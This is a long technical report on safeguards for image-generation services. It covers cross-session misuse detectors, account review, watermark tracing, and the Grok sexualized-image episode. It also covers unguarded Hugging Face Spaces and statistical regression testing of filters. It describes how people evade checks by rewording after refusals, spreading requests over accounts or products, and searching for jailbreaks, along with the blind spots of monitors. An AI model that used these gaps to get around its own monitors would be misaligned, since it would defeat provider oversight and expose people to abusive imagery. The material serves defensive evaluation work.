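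Villa and colleagues suggest using alternation between refusals and successes as a second signal. The designer's 20 versions may all succeed, while someone searching for the policy's limits gets a mixture of results. Villa and colleagues propose this as future research and report no detection rate or false-alarm rate.

Alternating results can also flag a user who has done nothing wrong. Suppose the nursing student submits the same prompt for her surgical diagram 20 times, and the image check wrongly blocks 30% of the pictures. The result would change between success and refusal about eight times on average (19 × 2 × 0.3 × 0.7). Her requests are similar and their results alternate, so she would trigger both signals. Counting only the changes between different prompts would help, but not if she reworded the prompt each time, as most people do after a refusal.

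These two signals are therefore better for choosing cases to review than for refusing requests automatically. A reviewer with the full record can see that the student kept adding medical context and that the image check caused every refusal.

### When the harm is spread over many conversations

A person can also collect the parts of something harmful in separate conversations. The requests may have little in common, and the service may never refuse any of them, so looking for similar requests or for alternating refusals and approvals would not reveal the pattern. Recent evidence on this problem comes mostly from language models.

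In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) scored every prompt, kept each user's 30 most suspicious ones, and had a language model judge those together. This avoids a weakness of checking only the most recent prompts, which fails when many harmless requests push the important ones out of the window. They tested the method on simulated users with 10 to 400 earlier prompts. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, ROC-AUC rose from 0.71 when judging single prompts to 0.86 when judging users. With Llama-Guard, a smaller safety model, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79. False alarms still increased significantly when harmful requests made up a small share of a user's history.

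*Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) tracks what a user has obtained instead of what the user asked for. Experts list the components that a particular kind of misuse requires, and a language model reads the system's answers in each session and marks which components they contain. The method combines the marks from all sessions, so a component stays marked once the user has it, and repeated or harmless sessions add nothing. It flags the user when a set share of the components has been marked. An image service could similarly record what its delivered pictures show, which might reveal that someone has collected the separate parts of a forged document.

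Isak and Dressman compared this with judging each session separately, using 336 scenarios. Separate judgments caught 44.6% of the attacks, and 96.2% of their flags were correct. Magnet caught 75.0%, and its published scores imply that about 95% of its flags were correct. An existing method, in which a language model judges only the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions, caught 72.0%, so most of Magnet's improvement over separate judgments came from looking across sessions. The test covered only phishing and homemade incendiary weapons, and assumed that each attacker used one account and didn't adapt to the detector. Magnet also can't detect a kind of misuse that the experts haven't listed.

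*When Memory Becomes a Vulnerability* (2025) describes a scanner that checks the stored conversation before it reaches the image generator. This is the only history check discussed here that researchers have tried on an image-generation system.

| Method | Tested on | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blacklight | Image classifiers | Every attack in the main test | Under 0.1% of ordinary pictures |
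| 30 most suspicious prompts, judged by Llama-3-70B | Language models | ROC-AUC of 0.86 | Higher when most requests are harmless |
| Magnet | Language-model agents | 75.0% of attacks | About 5% of flags |
| Similarity and alternation | Proposed for image generators | Not measured | Not measured |

Magnet's 5% depends on how common attackers were in the test. If half of the scenarios were attacks, the detector wrongly flagged about 3.6% of the harmless ones. Suppose a service has 100,000 accounts, 100 of which are used to collect something harmful. At the same rates, the detector would catch 75 of them and wrongly flag about 3,600 other accounts, so only one flag in 49 would be correct. A provider could still use such a detector to decide which accounts to examine, but not to suspend accounts automatically.

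### Review and suspension

OpenAI's system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 describe this kind of review for biological risks. After the conversation, human reviewers and reasoning models with advanced knowledge of biology look for misuse. They use the image monitor's analysis as one signal, so a picture flagged as suspicious can count toward a later decision about the account. OpenAI says it sometimes suspends accounts when it finds an ongoing pattern of misuse.

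For other kinds of harm, the cards say only that OpenAI has expanded its monitoring and enforcement, in real time and afterward, and runs several evaluation systems for the higher-risk categories involving minors. Neither card reports how many accounts the company has suspended or how often it did so by mistake.

If reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 3,675 flagged accounts in the example, they would need about 300 hours. The provider therefore has to rank the cases, first by severity of harm and then by strength of evidence. The reviewer should receive the whole series of requests in order, including the harmless ones, because a selection of the worst prompts can make almost anyone look suspicious.

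Short of suspending an account, a provider can warn the user, limit the number of requests or send the account's borderline prompts to a stronger check. The log should include the reviewer's decision, the reason for it and the policy version. If reviewers keep clearing the same kind of case, the detector needs a new threshold.

### Tracing a picture back to its record

Some violations are discovered only after a picture is already circulating. OpenAI adds two marks to pictures from Images 2.5 that can help show where they came from. The first is C2PA metadata, a standard record of a file's origin that is stored with the file. The second is SynthID, an invisible watermark from Google DeepMind in the picture itself, which OpenAI uses in ChatGPT, its coding product Codex and its API. Metadata can disappear when someone takes a screenshot or a website saves a new copy, so the watermark gives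 a second chance to identify the picture.

An investigator who receives a report can look for the metadata first and then the watermark. If either one identifies the service, the investigator can then look for the request in the log. The output hash can locate the request only from an exact copy of the image, because changing a single pixel gives a different hash. The log therefore also needs a fingerprint that still matches after resizing and compression. Blacklight's fingerprint is a poor choice for this, since resizing a picture changes nearly every stretch of pixel values.

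The investigator can see from the record which checks passed the picture and by what margin. The provider can then run the current checks on the same prompt and picture to find out whether a later version has already fixed the problem.

The marks themselves prove much less. OpenAI doesn't say that they carry an account or request number, so they may identify the service but not the person who used it. A mark also doesn't show that a picture breaks the policy or depicts something false, because someone may have used the service only to brighten a real photograph. A picture without a mark may still have come from the service and lost its mark later.

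### Shared accounts and changing accounts

Stateful detection treats each account as one person. A school or a design agency may have dozens of people on one account, and a company that builds an app on an image service may send thousands of customers' requests through one access key. Their combined history can look like misuse even if nobody has done anything wrong, and a suspension would affect them all. The provider can ask business customers to attach a pseudonymous identifier for the end user to each request, and can then act on that identifier instead of the whole account.

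People can also divide their requests among several accounts. Isak and Dressman suggest connecting accounts through payment methods, devices, login tokens or internet addresses, though they didn't test any of these. Each method can produce its own errors. For example, a family may share a payment card, and everyone in an office may share an internet address.

A detector that compares each request with those of all other users wouldn't need to link accounts, but *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues, 2023) showed that it can reveal to one user what another has submitted. A detector that examines each user separately avoids this leak but can't detect a pattern that someone spreads across several accounts.

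One compromise is to compare requests across accounts only in the later review. The leak occurs when one user's request changes the response another user gets, so keeping the comparison out of live responses gives users much less to observe. However, the service may deliver several more pictures before a reviewer acts, so this suits slow patterns of misuse better than urgent ones.

### How much to keep

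A complete log is itself a risk because it links medical questions, private photographs and sexual fantasies to the accounts that sent them. Most of this material comes from people who have broken no rules.

The provider can reduce this risk by keeping different parts of each log record for different lengths of time. For example, it might delete the prompts and uploads of unflagged requests after 30 days but keep the scores, verdicts and version numbers, without the account identifier, for two years, which is enough to compare the checks over time. It is harder to decide how long to keep the hash and fingerprint of a delivered picture, because the picture can circulate for years. If the provider keeps them longer than the prompt, it can confirm that it made the picture but can no longer find out what the user asked for.

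Storing only a hash of each prompt gives users limited protection, because prompts are often short and anyone with access to the hashes can hash likely prompts and look for a match. Including a secret value in the hash prevents this as long as the secret stays safe. *Blacklight* recommends replacing the secret whenever the system clears its stored fingerprints, for instance once a day. Old and new fingerprints then can't be compared, which is good for privacy but prevents the system from detecting any pattern that takes longer than a day to develop.

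Magnet's approach lets a provider store less text, by keeping a short list of components for each account and deleting the conversations. But a record that a user has obtained three of the five parts is damaging to that person, and nobody can check it without the conversations. A provider that might suspend an account because of such a record should keep the conversations until the appeal period ends.

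Who can see the log matters as much as how long it is kept. Reviewers rarely need to know whose request they are judging, so the system can store identities separately from requests and record each lookup. Staff who sample ordinary pictures to check quality don't need any account information.

Legal duties to report, preserve or delete material vary by country and by type of content, and they can conflict with a fixed deletion schedule. A provider should get legal advice on each kind of record before it sets the schedule. The advice is most urgent for sexual images of children, where staff need to know in advance what to report, what to preserve and who may open the file.

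## Applying the same checks in every product and model version

Most providers offer image generation through several products, and a person who gets a refusal in one can try another. A violating request therefore succeeds if any one product misses it, whereas layered checks within a single product must all miss it. If three products each catch 90% of violating requests and their misses are independent, someone who tries all three can get about 27% of those requests through (1 − 0.9³). If all three used the same check, the figure would be 10%.

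### How one policy comes to differ between products

In a chat product, a language model usually receives the request first and can refuse it. A developer who calls the image model through an API may not get that check. In OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o's image generator, the language model's check prevented some unsafe results that the other checks missed.

An editing tool accepts uploaded images, so it needs a check on the prompt and picture together, which a text-only product does not need. Older models often keep the checks they had at release, because providers tend to add new rules to the newest product first. Villa and colleagues sent the same 84 test prompts to DALL·E 2 and DALL·E 3. The results differed for 19 of them, and each model accepted some prompts that the other rejected.

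### Backporting checks to older models

Villa and colleagues propose "guardrail backporting," in which the provider builds each check as a separate module that all its image models can use. When the provider improves a check for the newest model, the older models get the improvement too.

This is fairly simple for checks on words or finished pictures. A check on the embedding is harder to share because the models may use different encoders, so the researchers suggest an extra pass through the newer one. For DALL·E 2, it would work like this:

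1. DALL·E 3's CLIP encoder turns the prompt into an embedding.
2. The safety filter for that encoder judges the embedding.
3. If the prompt passes, DALL·E 2's own CLIP encoder computes a second embedding.
4. DALL·E 2 generates the picture from the second embedding.

The two models then apply the same filter to the same prompt, so nobody can learn about the filter by comparing the models. Villa and colleagues describe this design but report no test of it.

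The extra computation is small because the encoder runs once, while the generator runs at every denoising step. But the provider has to keep the newer encoder in memory wherever the older model runs and maintain the connection between them.

Calibration is a bigger problem, because the filter classifies an embedding that the older generator doesn't use. It may refuse a prompt from which the older model would have made a harmless image, or pass one whose harmful meaning only the older encoder captures. The provider should therefore also keep the older model's own filter, although the two filters together will refuse more harmless prompts than either would alone.

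Even a well-designed shared check can have different effects on different models. Suppose 100 prompts get the same risk score, but the newer model would produce violating pictures from 60 of them and the older model would do so from 20. Blocking all 100 loses 40 harmless pictures on the newer model and 80 on the older one. If an image check catches 90% of violations, the provider could allow these prompts on the older model, deliver the 80 harmless pictures and miss about two violations. The image check needs testing on each model too, because a shared classifier such as FlowGuard's can be much less accurate on some generators than on others.

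When products share a check, one faulty update can also affect all of them at once. The provider can release each update to one product first and keep the previous version ready, though this makes the products briefly inconsistent. For severe harms, sharing a check is still usually better than giving a determined person several different checks to try to get past. If hardly anyone uses an older model, retiring it takes less work than backporting the current checks to it, and ensures that it no longer runs with outdated ones.

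### Who sets the thresholds in a cloud API

A company that builds an app on a cloud model can often change the provider's safety settings. Google Cloud divides the controls for its Gemini models on Vertex AI as follows:

| Control | Who sets it | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed filters | Google | Sexual images of children and copyrighted material |
| Configurable filters | Google builds them and the customer chooses the thresholds | Harms such as sexual content, hate, harassment and dangerous content, in responses only |
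| System instructions | The customer | Any rule the customer writes, provided the model follows it |
| A second Gemini model as a filter | The customer | Prompts and responses, including images, under the customer's own policy |

A configurable filter can block content rated low and above, medium and above, or only high. The rating can reflect the probability of harm, its severity or both. A picture that almost certainly contains mild sexual content would rate higher on probability, while one with a small chance of being explicit would rate higher on severity. A customer who doesn't know which measure the filter uses can't predict which picture it will block.

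Google recommends the default protection for workflows where nobody expects malicious input. For apps where malicious input is expected, Google suggests combining several controls, which adds cost and delay. The customer is therefore responsible for much of the protection in a public app, and two apps that use the same model can handle the same request differently even when both work as intended.

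Image generation has further settings, such as one that forbids faces. According to Google Cloud's image documentation, whether the filters allow children depends on the request settings or on whether the customer has been approved ("allowlisted"). The documentation also distinguishes a refusal by the model from a block by a filter. A filter block has its own reason code, but a model refusal usually comes as text with the finish reason STOP, which the API also uses for ordinary completed answers. An auditor who counts only the filter codes will miss those refusals and may wrongly conclude that one product is more permissive than another.

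The policy can allow such settings by stating how far customers may change each rule. A sensible arrangement would let customers tighten any rule but loosen only those for mild harms. The provider should log the customer's settings with each request so that a reviewer can tell a permitted difference from a broken check.

### The restrictions on Grok

Grok is a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which has since become SpaceX Super Intelligence. People can use it through a standalone app and website, or through an account on the social network X that replies to posts. Grok made image generation and editing available to all users in December 2025, according to a Virginia lawsuit described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026).

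People were soon using it to undress women and children in photographs. Engadget's *You can (sort of) block Grok from editing your uploaded photos* gives estimates of about 3 million sexualized images in 11 days, including 23,000 that depicted children. The company then restricted Grok in stages:

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | Where it applied |
|---|---|---|
| January 9 | Only paying subscribers could generate or edit images | Public replies from the Grok account on X |
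| January 14 | Nobody could edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing | The Grok account on X |
| January 14 | Nobody could generate pictures of real people in such clothing where this is illegal | The Grok account and Grok within X |
| January, exact day unclear | Nobody could generate or view pictures of real people in revealing clothing | Standalone Grok |
| By October 14 | People with UK internet addresses could not generate, view or share pornographic images | Standalone Grok |

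The first restriction limited the tool to paying users but did not change what it would draw. Fortune (2026) notes that paying users are, in theory, easier to identify if they misuse it. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that the change "simply made that generation profitable". According to TechSpot, free users could still edit images on X's desktop site and through a menu in its app. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) adds that users could still generate images in the standalone app without a subscription.

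X's January 14 statement, quoted by DW, covered paying subscribers too but mentioned only the Grok account and Grok in X. The next day, Matthews (2026) reported that a researcher could still use the standalone website to generate images that Grok on X would not produce.

Accounts conflict about what happened next on the standalone service. Ofcom, the UK's media regulator, says xAI restricted it around the time Ofcom opened its investigation into X in January. Virginia alleges that people could still create nonconsensual sexualized images through the app and website after X announced its changes. Both could be true if the restriction arrived late, applied only in some countries or worked badly. Ofcom does not describe any test of the restriction. CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content* reports that Reuters tested Grok and found that it still produced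 sexualized images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented.

### The investigations that followed

*International Regulators Draw The Line On AI-Generated Explicit Imagery* (Hancock, 2026) reports that in January, Malaysia and Indonesia became the first countries to block Grok. Ofcom opened its investigation into X on January 12, but said that gaps in the Online Safety Act prevented it from investigating how standalone Grok created illegal images. According to Ofcom, if a chatbot creates images without searching the internet, the act generally covers them only if they are pornographic or users can share them with other users of the chatbot. The standalone service therefore fell outside both X's first restrictions and the main UK investigation.

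In October, Ofcom said it would now decide whether X had complied with its duties on illegal content. If it has reasonable grounds to think X did not comply, it will issue a provisional view, and X can respond before the final decision.

The European Commission's investigation was also still open in early December. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, points out that X has published three annual risk reports under the act without assessing Grok. She found that the company offers Grok in three variants, and argues that Grok is either part of X or a related system that X should have assessed. If the Commission agrees, large platforms will find it harder to leave a connected product out of their risk assessments.

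On November 23, Virginia and Oregon sued several of Musk's companies under state consumer protection laws. Virginia claims X misled the public about its safeguards and seeks $2,500 for each willful violation. The company replied that it had promptly tightened its protections when people misused the tool and that it acts against accounts and notifies the police.

### Checks on open models

When a developer releases a model's weights, the safety check that comes with them is usually separate code that screens each generated picture before the software returns it. The developer can switch the check on by default and require it in the license, but whoever runs the model controls whether the check runs. Users control this on their own computers, but on a website only the host can enforce the check for every visitor. Safety training stays in the weights when the model is shared, but Alam and colleagues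 found that further training can weaken it.

A host's ban also applies only to its own site. After the model-sharing site Civitai banned models that imitate real people, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

Hugging Face also lets people run models in a browser through small apps called Spaces. Each Space's author writes its code, and Hugging Face can supply the computers that run it. The company's policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), written for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examines how well Spaces enforce this policy.

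Researchers collected popular Hugging Face Spaces for 14 kinds of generation and had a language model review the code of those that produce images or video. Of the nearly 500 Spaces reviewed, only 3%, or about 15, had an output check, and none checked prompts or uploaded images. Most of the output checks used Stable Diffusion's safety checker. The researchers give no error rate for the review, which could have missed protections outside a Space's code.

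Next, they tested nine models behind the highest-ranked image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a single direct request to undress that person. Seven complied. The test was small, but the request was so plain that any working check for this harm should have stopped it.

The researchers also ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week, which logged requests and returned an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 different submissions, 73% were sexual, and 83% of those were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualize the person in the picture. About 6.7% of the sexual requests, or roughly 53, targeted a minor. Bouchaud and Semenzin consider the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised the Spaces for sexual content, but this is doubtful because people who received an error may have reworded their request and tried again. To protect privacy,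 the researchers didn't record accounts, so they can't tell how many people sent the requests.

In a letter to Hugging Face, Senator Margaret Hassan of the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) wrote that the company had reportedly acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and said it was working on the problem. The company also reportedly said that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform would not be technically possible. Hassan asked what had prevented such checks, and which responsibilities belong to Hugging Face, the Space's operator, the model's developer and any outside service.

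The technical objection has some merit, because every Space runs its author's code and the platform can't assume that all prompts and pictures pass through one point. But Hugging Face could provide a standard check and host image-editing Spaces only if they use it. It could also test the apps. In August, AI Forensics' *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) announced a prototype that automatically finds Spaces capable of producing these images. The platform could use such a tool to identify Spaces to fix or remove, though it would not check individual requests.

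An EU ban on AI systems designed to create nonconsensual intimate images took effect in December 2026, after the study. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, the ban also covers systems without reasonable safeguards against producing such images.

### A coverage table for auditors

An auditor can compare products using a table with a row for each way to reach an image model and a column for each check. A single row per product would be too broad. Grok's first restriction, for example, covered public replies on X but not the editing menu in the same app. Each cell should give the version of the check, "none" or "customer sets it", confirmed by a logged test request. If versions differ within a column, identical requests could get different answers.

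The first two rows are invented examples. The auditor fills in the others and adds a row for each further entry point.

| Entry point | User's prompt | Rewritten prompt | Prompt and upload together | During generation | Finished image | Who can change the settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Example: chat app* | Version 5 | Version 5 | Version 3 | None | Version 8 | Provider |
| *Example: older model in the API* | Version 2 | No rewriting | No uploads | None | Customer sets it | Customer, within limits |
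| Chat app | | | | | | |
| Standalone website | | | | | | |
| Current model in the API | | | | | | |
| Older model in the API | | | | | | |
| Editing tool | | | | | | |
| Social network or partner app | | | | | | |
| Open weights on a hosting site | | | | | | |

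## Testing the whole system before and after a change

A coverage table records which checks run at each entry point, but not how well they work together. To find that out, a provider has to send test requests through the whole system and examine what a user would receive. It should repeat the test whenever it changes the policy, a check, the rewriter, the encoder or the generator.

### What to test

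| Test cases | Example | Right outcome | What a failure reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating prompts | Graphic injury as the subject | A refusal or a safe picture | A missed violation |
| Allowed prompts near the boundary | A surgical diagram for a nursing course | The picture the user asked for | A false refusal |
| Ordinary prompts | A heron by a canal | The picture the user asked for | A fault that affects everyone |
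| Translations | The prompts above in every language the service supports | Same as for the original | A language with weaker checks |
| Edits | An instruction with an uploaded picture | Depends on the pair | A check that ignores the picture |
| Series of requests | Several edits in a row | A stop when the result breaks the policy | A check without the history |

Speakers of each language should check the translations, since a translation error may change the correct outcome for a prompt. Tests of image edits should pair the same instruction with some pictures that make it harmless and others that make it harmful.

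A new feature may need its own group. OpenAI added restrictions for the animations in Images 2.6, some stricter than those for still pictures, according to Arab 48's *"تشات جي بي تي" يحصل على أدوات جديدة لإنشاء الصور المتحركة وتحريرها* (2026). The company says violations caused by movement remain hard to detect, so a test should score the whole loop as well as the individual frames.

### Running and scoring the test

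The provider should write down the right outcome for each case before the test, so that nobody can adjust the standard to fit the results. The procedure is then as follows:

1. Record the version of every component and of the policy, and change nothing until the test ends.
2. Send each case through the old system and the new one, using the same entry point and settings. Repeat it several times.
3. Let every check give a verdict, even if an earlier one has already refused the request.
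4. Score what the user would have received.
5. Compare the two systems case by case, with separate results for each group and each kind of harm.

The third step requires generating pictures from prompts that the live service would refuse. A provider must not do this with prompts for sexual images of children. For those prompts, it can test only whether the prompt check refuses them.

A violating prompt can end in a safe picture, a block or an unsafe picture that reaches the user. An allowed prompt can end in the requested picture, a noticeably different one or a refusal. The provider needs to count timeouts and errors separately, or a system that crashes often will look safe. It also needs scores for both kinds of prompt, as OpenAI had for GPT-4o's image generator.

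The verdicts from each stage can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the final outcomes. Suppose 1% of violating prompts lead to an unsafe picture both before and after an update, but the prompt check now catches 50% of violations instead of 77%. The image check has so far compensated for the additional misses, but the service now depends on it much more. The refusals from the same test can also be used in the comparison of response times described earlier.

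### Prompts from real pictures

RevGen, the test set published with *InGuard*, contains 10,000 prompts based on real pictures. The team built it in four steps:

1. They collected pictures from the internet to cover the harms they wanted to test.
2. A vision-language model turned each picture into prompts in English and Chinese that should make a generator reproduce its main elements.
3. A language model inserted well-known characters into some of the harmless prompts, because the collection had too few pictures of them.
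4. Software grouped similar prompts and took a limited number from each group, so that no single type of scene dominated.

All the prompts from one picture went into the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, a classifier could have been trained on the English version of a prompt and tested on the Chinese version.

The team also measured how often the prompts produce risky pictures when no guardrail is active. Across five generators, the rate was 31% to 77% for RevGen's pornography prompts and 3% to 16% for I2P. On Qwen-Image-2512, 1,000 prompts would yield about 517 unsafe pictures with RevGen and 43 with I2P, so I2P would test the image check far less. Prompt collections made by attacking older models can also become outdated. Only 1% to 26% of the prompts in one such collection, MMA-Diffusion, produced pornography on the five generators.

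RevGen's harmless prompts are more unusual, and some are close to a forbidden category. For the rule on five restricted characters, the team wrote prompts for three kinds of allowed character: other copyrighted characters, characters from the same series (such as Patrick Star from SpongeBob), and lookalikes (such as a round blue robot animal that resembles Doraemon). A check that has learned only a character's general look will wrongly flag the lookalike.

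Ordinary prompts would rarely expose such an error. Suppose 1% of a service's allowed requests are near the boundary, and an update raises the false refusal rate for these from 5% to 15%. A test with 1,000 ordinary allowed requests would include about ten of them, so the expected number of false refusals would rise from 0.5 to 1.5, too small a change to notice. In a test with 1,000 allowed prompts near the boundary, it would rise from 50 to 150. Across the whole service, the update would wrongly refuse only one more allowed request in 1,000, so 15% would be the wrong figure to report for the service as a whole.

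RevGen covers only pornography, gore and the five characters, so it can't test a complete policy. It also favors InGuard somewhat, because the team made the training and test prompts by the same process.

Li, Shi and colleagues, in *T2ISafety*, cover much more ground:

| | RevGen | T2ISafety |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 10,000 | About 70,000, split between testing and making pictures for the dataset |
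| Source | Descriptions of real pictures | Mostly prompts from public collections |
| Coverage | Pornography, gore and five characters | 44 categories of toxicity, privacy and fairness |
| Labels | Severity grades for pornography and gore | Safe or unsafe, with a category |
| Allowed prompts near the boundary | Yes | No |

T2ISafety also includes 68,000 images labeled by people. Two annotators judged each image, and if they disagreed, a third joined and the majority decided. These labels were used to train ImageGuard, an automated grader. T2ISafety is therefore the better starting point for finding kinds of harm that a policy has missed, while RevGen is better for finding false refusals. Neither replaces a provider's own test cases, because some of the boundaries in its policy will be different.

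*A Safety Report*, a 2026 evaluation of seven commercial models, applied T2ISafety to two image generators. Google's Nano Banana Pro had a safe rate of 52%, and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5 had 40%. Nano Banana Pro often turned a harmful request into a milder picture, while Seedream usually blocked the request or, if its filters missed it, produced a highly toxic picture. A single safe rate doesn't show this difference, which is a good reason to count safe pictures and blocks separately.

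### The results for Images 2.5

OpenAI reports its results for Images 2.5 in this way. It tested two new models, Sunburst and Flare, with prompts designed to produce violations. Sunburst produces more precise detail, and Flare is faster. The table gives the overall results and some of Sunburst's results by category.

| Prompts | Model | Safe picture (%) | Blocked (%) | Unsafe picture shown (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
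| All | Images 2.0 | 75.2 | 23.1 | 1.64 |
| All | Flare | 79.4 | 19.2 | 1.41 |
| All | Sunburst | 77.0 | 21.9 | 1.09 |
| Sexual | Sunburst | 10.4 | 89.1 | 0.52 |
| Political | Sunburst | 90.4 | 9.2 | 0.35 |
| Wrongdoing | Sunburst | 86.9 | 10.2 | 2.86 |
| Extremism | Sunburst | 84.6 | 15.4 | 0.00 |

Sexual and political prompts have similarly low rates of unsafe pictures, but for different reasons. The system blocked 89% of the sexual prompts, while 90% of the political ones produced a safe picture. If an update disabled every block, up to 90% of the sexual prompts could produce an unsafe picture, compared with about 10% of the political ones. Sexual content therefore needs especially thorough testing when the safety monitor changes. The other categories need more testing when the generator changes, because their low rates depend largely on the generator producing something harmless.

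Blocking is weakest for wrongdoing. The system blocked 10.2% of these prompts and showed an unsafe picture for 2.9%, so unsafe pictures made up about one in five of these two outcomes combined. For sexual content, they made up about one in 170. These ratios approximate how often the system misses unsafe prompts, because some blocked prompts might have produced harmless pictures.

The rates also depend heavily on the test. In OpenAI's earlier evaluation, 0.87% of the Images 2.0 pictures in standard mode were violating and undetected, but the same product scored 1.64% as the baseline here. Arab 48 reports that the new Images 2.6 has rates of 1.72% for Sunburst and 2.14% for Flare on 3,077 prompts. Those are higher than the 1.09% and 1.41% for Images 2.5, but OpenAI found no significant overall difference when it compared the two generations directly. A provider should therefore rerun the old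 system on the current test instead of taking its score from an old report.

### Comparing two systems on the same prompts

OpenAI reports no statistically significant differences between Images 2.5 and Images 2.0 in how often they showed unsafe pictures. It used McNemar's test, which suits this comparison because both systems receive the same prompts.

The test ignores prompts on which both systems succeed or both fail, since these don't favor either one. Let b be the number of prompts that fail only on the old system and c the number that fail only on the new one. If the systems are equally safe, each of these b + c prompts is as likely to fall in one group as the other, like a coin toss. When c is the smaller number, the exact two-sided p-value is

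p = 2 × P(X ≤ c)

where X is the number of heads in b + c fair tosses.

Suppose the old system shows 20 unsafe pictures and the new one 14, and 12 of the prompts fail on both. Then 8 prompts fail only on the old system (b) and 2 fail only on the new one (c). Ten coin tosses give two heads or fewer with a probability of 0.055, so the two-sided p is 0.11. The fall from 20 to 14 could easily be chance.

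OpenAI does not publish the number of prompts for Images 2.5. The overall percentages fit 3,112, the number of images in its Images 2.0 test, though other totals would fit too. With 3,112 prompts, Images 2.0 would have produced 51 unsafe pictures, Flare 44 and Sunburst 34. The p-value for the difference between Images 2.0 and Sunburst would be about 0.08 if they never failed on the same prompt, and about 0.02, which is significant, if they both failed on 20 of the prompts. OpenAI found no significant difference, so if these counts are right, the two systems must have failed mostly on different prompts. A prompt that produces an unsafe picture in one run may therefore produce a safe one in the next, which is why repeated runs matter.

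A non-significant result also doesn't show that nothing changed. With the same counts and no shared failures, the 95% interval for Sunburst runs from a fall of 1.1 percentage points to a rise of 0.03. For Flare, it runs from a fall of 0.8 to a rise of 0.4. A provider can use these intervals to decide whether to release the change if it sets the largest acceptable increase before the test. If the limit were 0.2 points, Sunburst would pass, but Flare would need a larger test.

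That larger test needs about 7,800 prompts to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 1.5%, if the two systems' failures are unrelated.

Testing many categories makes it more likely that some differences will appear significant by chance. OpenAI ran 60 tests, comparing three outcomes for two models, overall and in nine categories. At the 5% level, about three could appear significant by chance. OpenAI marks 12 as significant and notes that it did not correct for the number of tests. All 12 concern the share of safe pictures or the share of blocks. The new models produced safe pictures more often, so the system had less to block, but the evidence that fewer unsafe pictures reached users is weaker.

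### What a result of zero means

Images 2.0 showed unsafe pictures for 2.56% of extremism prompts, while Sunburst and Flare showed none. The published extremism percentages are consistent with as few as 39 prompts, so the improvement may be a difference of one picture.

If a system fails at a true rate of r, the chance of no failures in n independent attempts is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a zero:

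r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 39 prompts, r is 7.4%. The percentages would also fit 78 prompts, which would lower r to 3.8%. Either way, the zero for extremism is weaker evidence than the 0.52% for sexual content, which fits one unsafe picture in 193 prompts. For larger tests, r is about 3/n, so a provider that wants to show a failure rate below 0.1% needs about 3,000 prompts without a failure. Those prompts must also be varied, because 3,000 versions of one request would show little about the rest of the category.

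### An outside test with the opposite result

In October 2026, the security company White Circle reported that newer image models were easier to get past than their predecessors. EURweb relays its figures for nudity from the site Startup Fortune. Google's Nano Banana 2.1 failed in 20.7% of attempts, compared with 9.5% for Nano Banana 2. OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5-Flare failed in 7.8%, compared with 3.3% for GPT-Image-2. The Swiss news site Watson, in *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google*, does not confirm these figures, but it cites Ars Technica's report that White Circle found both newer systems clearly easier to get past.

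OpenAI's test, by contrast, found slightly fewer unsafe pictures with Flare than with Images 2.0. Part of the gap between the two tests' rates comes from how White Circle counted failures. It made three pictures from each prompt and counted the attempt as a failure if at least one broke the rule, so Flare's 7.8% could mean that as few as 2.6% of the pictures were unsafe. But White Circle counted the older model's failures the same way, so the method doesn't explain why its rate rose with Flare.

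The more important difference is that OpenAI used a fixed set of prompts, while White Circle searched for new ones that worked. A new model can do better than the old one on the fixed prompts and still have more weaknesses that a search could find. OpenAI says its findings apply only to its fixed test set and the models and safeguards it evaluated.

OpenAI's sexual category is also too small to settle the question. Its percentages are consistent with four unsafe pictures for Images 2.0 and two for Flare among 193 prompts, so the test could easily miss a real increase. OpenAI evaluated its complete system, while White Circle used a public API, according to Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos en el 13%* (2026). That API may not run all of ChatGPT's checks, so the two tests may not have covered the same ones.

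White Circle suggests that more capable models may follow unusual instructions better, or that companies may have prioritized capabilities over safeguards. Watson notes that neither explanation has been proven. EURweb doesn't give the number of attempts, so readers can't calculate the uncertainty. White Circle sells AI security, so it has an interest in finding weaknesses, while OpenAI has the opposite interest. The two results are compatible, and a provider should run both types of test, because a fixed set is better for comparing versions and a fresh search by outsiders is better for finding what the fixed set lacks.

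### Errors by the grader

When a test has thousands of pictures, a model usually grades them. *RISE* (Kharlapenko, Bratchikov and colleagues, 2026), the preprint behind White Circle's findings, compared several graders with human labels. The table gives the results for nudity. Precision is the share of a grader's flags that are correct.

| Grader | Nano Banana Pro: precision / recall (%) | DALL·E 3: precision / recall (%) | GPT-Image-2: precision / recall (%) |
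|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with detailed criteria | 51 / 73 | 67 / 70 | 68 / 71 |
| InternVL2, a vision-language model | 19 / 88 | 35 / 79 | 33 / 95 |
| NudeNet | 60 / 12 | 67 / 8 | 71 / 24 |
| Q16 | 16 / 81 | 27 / 57 | 80 / 19 |

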